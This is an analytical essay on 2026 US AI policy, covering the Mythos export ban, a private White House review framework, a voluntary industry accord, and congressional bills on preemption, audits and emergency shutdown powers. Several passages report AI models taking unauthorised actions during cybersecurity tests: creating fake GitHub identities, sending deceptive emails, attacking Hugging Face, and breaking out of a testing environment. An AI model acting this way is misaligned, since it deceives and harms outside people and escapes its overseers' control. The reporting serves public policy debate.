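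Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) saw an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider how they would determine their users' nationality.

The directive did not violate the licensing clause, which covers only section 3 of the order, but it weakens the assurance that developers might have drawn from that clause. It was harder on innovation than a 30-day review would have been, because it suddenly cut off customers who had already built products on the models. Companies cannot plan for an order that arrives after release as they can for a fixed review period.

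Developers could conclude from the episode that early cooperation might let them settle officials' concerns before a launch, or that it might give officials the evidence they need for a ban. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the suspension would affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework on schedule in early August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. It kept the document private, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended or heard about the briefings.

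According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that developers should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and that officials from several agencies will review them.

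Models under review must stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees" will have limited access to them. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's staff could not freely use their model while the government examined it. If so, the framework would address the risks of using unreleased models internally, which companies can do for months and which much earlier policy had neglected. But Order 14409 calls for protection against insiders when agencies get access, so "employees" could also mean government employees. The difference matters a good deal to developers that use their newest models to write code, because Nolan's reading would restrict that work during a review.

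The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to justify on security grounds. A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic had done in June, but nobody can recall copies of an open one. Nolan points out that the exclusion also omits the Chinese open models that most worry Washington. That loss may be small, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to submit a model to the NSA. American open models are the more important omission, because their developers might have agreed to take part.

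Those developers are not necessarily pleased to be left out. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. This resembles Sacks's fear, except that the pressure would come from buyers and would favour the largest companies. Semafor noted before the briefing that smaller developers also have trouble deciding whether to join a scheme they have not read.

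The administration defended the secrecy only briefly. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An unnamed White House official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Publishing the benchmark could show an adversary which attacks American agencies know how to look for, which is a good reason to keep it secret. That reason does not cover the application rules, the length of the review or the meaning of "state-of-the-art".

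People with very different aims objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who supports a bill on frontier AI, wanted a civilian agency in charge so the public could question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

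Thierer's charge of arbitrariness is fair, because a developer cannot check whether officials apply a secret rule consistently. His claim about burden is less certain, because a company could ignore Trump's framework without breaking any law, but not Biden's reporting rule.

### The accord of 29 September

By the autumn, the danger that had prompted the order looked different. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Nolan, Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but researchers did not fully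 understand why the models had acted against real targets.

A benchmark of hacking ability would show that both models were capable of such attacks, but not necessarily whether either would carry them out unprompted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed such incidents during the summer, and on 29 September they signed an agreement with Trump that addressed the problem directly.

Trump published the two-page document on Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of July 2023, did not sign. Zuckerberg said the leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree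 to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

They began by making each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and for earning the public's trust. The longest published extracts, in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), set out four layers of controls. The companies set deadlines for these controls on 3 December, at a meeting with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

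| Layer | Promise in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
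| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

In some ways the accord goes further than the commitments of 2023. The earlier promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released, while the new controls cover frontier models in training and in use. The companies also agreed to independent auditors, which they had left unsettled in 2023. But they had promised then to publish test results, whereas under the four layers the auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's board, and the company does not have to make them public.

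The audit is also limited to whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so an auditor could approve a weak control that worked as the company designed it. The minimum standards due in January might fix this, but each company will set its own.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter requirements would probably bring her business. Her question is still good, because the four layers set no qualifications for auditors, and the company being audited chooses and pays its own. California's new register of AI auditors could supply some standards if companies chose to hire from it.

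### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and pointed out that he had signed it as president, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. His signature did not give it legal force. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, described it more exactly as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

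Trump said the companies would enforce the accord by "policing each other" because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they have little access to one another's internal controls and share an interest in avoiding a scandal that leads to regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety.

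The accord says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" eventually, but it gives no date or condition. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development. Companies might still welcome a law once they had paid for auditors and committees, because it would impose the same expense on their competitors. Amodei said only that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

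### Safety without the name, duties without force

The description "safety policy under another name" fits the accord much better than the order. Order 14409 deals with hacking and hardly touches on what a model might do against its operator's wishes. The accord calls for companies to monitor alignment, which is central to AI safety, and to prevent unintended intrusions. A presidential memorandum that Trump issued three days after the June order also fits that description. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Safety researchers want AI to have the same properties, although the government sought them here as a customer.

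The administration therefore resumed much of the work it had stopped calling AI safety, but through documents that give the public little information and developers no enforceable duties. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Thierer called its voluntary character a "fiction". Both can be right, because the order does not oblige a reckless company to do anything, yet a company that depends on federal contracts or export permission may find it difficult to refuse a request from the NSA.

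Other laws could make parts of the accord enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that copies the four layers into its published safety framework must follow them. Regulators can also act against companies that deceive consumers, for example by advertising an audit they never commissioned. Both routes depend on specific promises, because it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to "aim" to hold a meeting.

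Trump told agencies how to choose models for review and how long they could keep them, but Order 14409 has a larger omission in that it contains no instructions for officials who conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. They can ask the developer to wait. The only example of what might follow if the developer declines is the June export ban, which the Commerce Department imposed on models that customers already had.

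## "One national standard" in Congress

Trump's testing scheme was voluntary for developers. In 2026, members of Congress proposed bills that would require audits and incident reports. Much of the debate over these bills was about how a federal law should affect state laws such as California's SB 53.

Supporters of "one national standard" argue that if every state writes its own AI law, a developer may have to follow dozens of them, and a start-up can afford fewer lawyers than Google. They say one federal law would spare companies that expense and still protect the public. This is a new form of the low-cost claim, because the saving comes from having fewer sets of rules, however strict each one is. The phrase can describe a strict federal law or a weak one, which helps explain why people with opposite aims could use it.

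### Ceiling and minimum

A federal ceiling prevents states from requiring more of developers than Congress does, while a federal minimum, which American politicians usually call a floor, lets states set stricter rules.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Suppose Congress passed a law with the same duties but allowed 30 days to report incidents.

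| | Federal minimum | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting to California | 15 days | None; the developer reports to federal officials within 30 days |
| SB 53's duty to follow a published framework | California can still enforce it | Only the federal version applies |
| The mandatory tests and shutdown orders in Newsom's November 2026 recommendations | California could enact them | California could not enact them |
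| A danger that Congress overlooked | Any state could act | States would have to wait for Congress |

A federal minimum need not double the paperwork, because SB 53 already allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is about as strict as the state's own. State laws also differed less than critics suggest, at least for frontier models. AEI found that the laws in California, New York and Illinois have the same main elements. But California's rules would differ substantially from the other two states' if it adopted Newsom's recommendations, so the complaint about differing rules gets stronger as states become more ambitious.

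Safety can also be a reason to prefer a ceiling, because federal officials have access to classified intelligence and national laboratories that a state emergency office lacks. But a mistake in a ceiling applies in every state. If Congress sets a threshold too high, for example, no state can cover the models below it.

### Preemption with nothing in its place

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators reworked the moratorium so that states that kept regulating AI would lose access to some federal broadband money. Republican governors and attorneys general joined Democrats in opposing it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it. The moratorium would have made the rules for companies more uniform across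 states by leaving almost no rules written for AI in force, and its opponents could attack it without defending any particular state law.

Trump then pursued preemption by executive order. On 11 December 2025, he told the White House science office to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflicted with his policy (Mitchell 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). He also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and told officials to look for federal money they could withhold from states whose AI laws they considered burdensome.

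In March 2026, the White House published its legislative framework, which asked Congress to keep states from regulating the development of AI and advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Following both recommendations would have reduced the states' power while transferring little of it to anyone else.

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that, until Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the administration dealt with national security risks from AI mainly by dismissing them and trying to preempt state safety laws. By June, supporters of preemption in Congress were offering substantial federal duties in return.

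### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte said it would promote innovation and protect Americans from emerging risks. Trahan promised to meet AI's challenges "without smothering American innovation", as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

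The draft's duties for developers go well beyond SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to audit them. Auditors would check whether the company was keeping its commitments and whether those commitments were good enough. SB 53 leaves the second judgment to the company. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* reports that the audits would take place twice a year. Fines could reach $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

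Obernolte and Trahan also wanted to write the Commerce Department's testing center into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current allocation. If this passed, a president could no longer abolish the center by order, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws such as those on fraud and negligence would still apply. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a gentler word than "preempt". Roll Call found that the draft does not distinguish between the two. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

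The word "development" was too broad. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would also override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, and the federal duties would not replace it. Companies would also get less certainty than "one national standard" implies because, as DLA Piper notes, the federal framework and audit rules would expire after three years, along with the preemption of state laws. This protects the public by ensuring that preemption does not outlast the federal rules, but developers would have to prepare for another fight over state laws in 2029 or 2030.

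House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked that it addressed loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

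Steinhauser's test is useful because it considers the total gains and losses for people. Bullock applied much the same test and called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance as written because it preempted so much.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In the release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said, "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites." Obernolte promised to keep regulation up to date "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

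The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The summary names SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still pass laws on the use of AI, children's safety and their own purchases of AI, and California's rule on training data would probably survive.

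The bill's duties increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to give a licensed evaluator continuous access to their records. The tiers address the worry about start-ups more directly than preemption does, because they exempt small firms from the expensive duties.

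For the largest developers, the evaluator judges whether precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Obernolte and Trahan thus make the balance between innovation and safety part of the legal test. An evaluator could approve a more dangerous model because it was more useful. Drug regulators make similar judgements using trial data, but an AI evaluator might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small and uncertain chance of an attack that kills thousands. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree, and a company could hire the more lenient one.

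The bill also sets out what would happen if officials found a model too dangerous to release, which Order 14409 leaves open. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

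The clause would bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be valuable to developers after the export controls of June 2026, which cut off Anthropic's customers without any such procedure. The clause might not prevent a repeat, since officials could give a different national security reason.

The federal bill may be stricter on incident reporting than the laws it would displace. Trahan's summary lists loss of control without California's condition that it cause death or injury, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The objection that the federal ceiling would displace stronger protections in SB 53 may therefore not apply to incident reporting.

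*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that the bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections for employees, although its reporting channel accepts submissions from the public. An engineer who told the government about a hidden incident could then lose their job. California's whistleblower protections might survive, because whistleblowing is not one of the three subjects the bill would bar states from regulating.

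The rewrite won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, had been concerned about that draft but called the new version "the strongest AI safety proposal to date" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. She cited its narrower preemption and strong audits.

### The rival proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had their own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to assess advanced AI. Hawley called it "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), but a developer that refused to take part could not legally release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Requiring developers to take part is less strict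 than requiring them to pass a test, but the bill is still closer to licensing than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes it as six points without legislative text. NIST would write the standards, government and outside groups would conduct "continuous" testing of models, and companies would report unsafe recursive self-improvement. The framework went further than a bill she had co-sponsored earlier in the year, under which the Commerce Department's center would write voluntary testing standards.

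On 19 November, three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Her support shows that a minimum standard can appeal to conservatives who care about states' rights, the same concern that had turned Republican governors against the moratorium.

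| Proposal | Testing and audits | Reports to government | Power to stop or correct a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed auditors, twice a year | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Court injunctions; fines up to $1 million a day | No state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Yearly audits; continuous evaluation of the largest developers | Incidents; large developers also report catastrophic risks, including from internal use | Temporary emergency orders; fines up to $10 million a day for violating them | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |
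| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department programme | Information about models on request | No release by developers that refuse to take part | No preemption |
| Cantwell's framework | Continuous testing by government and outside groups; audits | Safety incidents | Undecided; possible civil or criminal penalties | None announced |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside check of companies' work | Safety incidents | Emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger; civil penalties | States may go further |

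The language around the proposals was also changing. Jacobs began her case with "No industry gets to police itself", in contrast to the September accord, under which Trump expected technology companies to police one another. The word "innovation" appears once in her group's announcement, where Beyer looks forward to "an age of responsible AI innovation". Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

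Anthropic also wrote a bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state rules without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The draft would override some state laws, which is consistent with that position only if the draft itself counts as rigorous. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording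 on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Costs of a patchwork, costs of a ceiling

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it is "a unifying, preemptive statute". In Londono (2026), *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, he cites other digital technologies, where he thinks a patchwork of rules proved costly, confusing and self-defeating. Developers similarly object that under a federal minimum they would pay for federal audits and still have to follow whatever California adds, so a law presented as simplification could leave them with an extra set of rules.

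These are real costs, but their size depends on how far state laws differ, and a company can often satisfy several laws by following the strictest. If one state asks for a report in 15 days and another in 30, a company can comply with both by reporting within 15, but it could not comply with both if one state required it to publish a test result that the other required it to keep secret. Congress could preempt only the rules that conflict. Developers might reply that following the strictest law everywhere lets California regulate the whole country, although nobody outside California elected its legislators. That objection is about democracy, and a libertarian who favours competition between states may find it awkward to make.

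Safety groups defend the states mostly on their record. Carson described state lawmakers as a backstop over two decades in which Congress had stalled. The record on frontier models supports him, since SB 53 was in force before Congress had passed any comparable rule. But that record is a weaker argument for rejecting every federal ceiling on state rules. California's law did not capture the most important incident of 2026, and a federal law that did might protect Californians better even if their state lost some powers. Congress could, however, later weaken the federal duties and keep the ceiling. The June draft partly addressed this risk by having the duties and the ceiling expire on the same date, and a later bill could revive that provision.

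### "Smother" and "hoax"

By September the sponsors had reason to expect progress on their bills. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI then warned publicly that the companies' products might threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.

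The leaders who control the timetable were not persuaded. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that he indicated the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess. Trahan had used almost the same words as Johnson in June to promote a bill. When both sides promise not to smother innovation, voters cannot tell from that promise whether a politician wants a law.

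On 14 September, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. Vance had already given an answer in Paris when he said that large companies may want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Trump also warned that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

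Fifteen days later he signed the accord in which companies promised to monitor their models' alignment. He could believe without contradiction that the risk of extinction is a hoax and that unintended hacking is a problem. But the post made it harder for Republicans in Congress to justify a bill by citing catastrophic risk, which both of Obernolte's texts define to include a model escaping control.

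### What a choice between safety and innovation measures

Supporters of regulation could draw a strong argument from polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes the first result as support for requiring models to meet independent benchmarks. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. By that account, the security framing matches the public's fears better than warnings about loss of control.

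Other polls asked people to choose between priorities. In May Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether protecting the public interest or promoting innovation mattered more in AI policy, and 80 percent chose protection while 19 percent chose innovation. Napolitan News Service (2026) posed a harder choice in March, asking 1,000 registered voters whether they worried more about limited regulation or about strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead in AI. Limited regulation was the bigger worry for 43 percent and strict regulation for 33 percent, with 23 percent unsure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see limited regulation as the bigger risk, by 48 percent to 42.

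Regulation led by 61 points in one poll and 10 in the other. Wording probably explains much of the difference, since naming a rival makes the downside of regulation more vivid and "strict government regulations" sounds harsher than protecting the public. But the polls also differed in date and method. In a third survey, of 2,702 registered voters in April, a majority favored stricter rules even when the question mentioned China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

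A forced choice can show which value people put first, and the result was the same each time. It cannot show how much innovation they would give up, because they were not asked to accept a specific loss, such as a treatment arriving two years later. It also presents safety and innovation as rivals, which leaves no suitable answer for respondents who agree with Houchin that they are not opposites. The result therefore cannot show whether the public believes politicians who present the two as compatible. Support for independent standards also does not settle who should write them. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Jacobs could both cite the 86 percent. Cruz wants "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal standard that deals with the patchwork of state laws, while Jacobs wants outside checks and freedom for the states.

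People also do not always vote on the preferences they state to pollsters. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, and Democrats led 51 percent to 39. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election is therefore weak evidence that voters demanded an AI law. Candidates will still have noticed that pro-safety campaign groups did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

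### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline, and Beyer was asking experts to comment on the text. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, had said in October that he was working on an AI bill, without Cantwell's involvement. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

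WilmerHale, a law firm, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Cantwell could return to the chair of the Commerce Committee. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, but most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Democrats can now reject preemption that comes without federal standards, as senators of both parties did in 2025. They cannot enact minimum federal standards on their own, and the Republicans whose votes they need have asked for preemption in every round so far, with Maloy a notable exception. The most likely bargain resembles the FRONTIER Act, in which states give up authority over a few subjects in return for federal audits and emergency powers. The parties would then dispute how many subjects to include and for how long.
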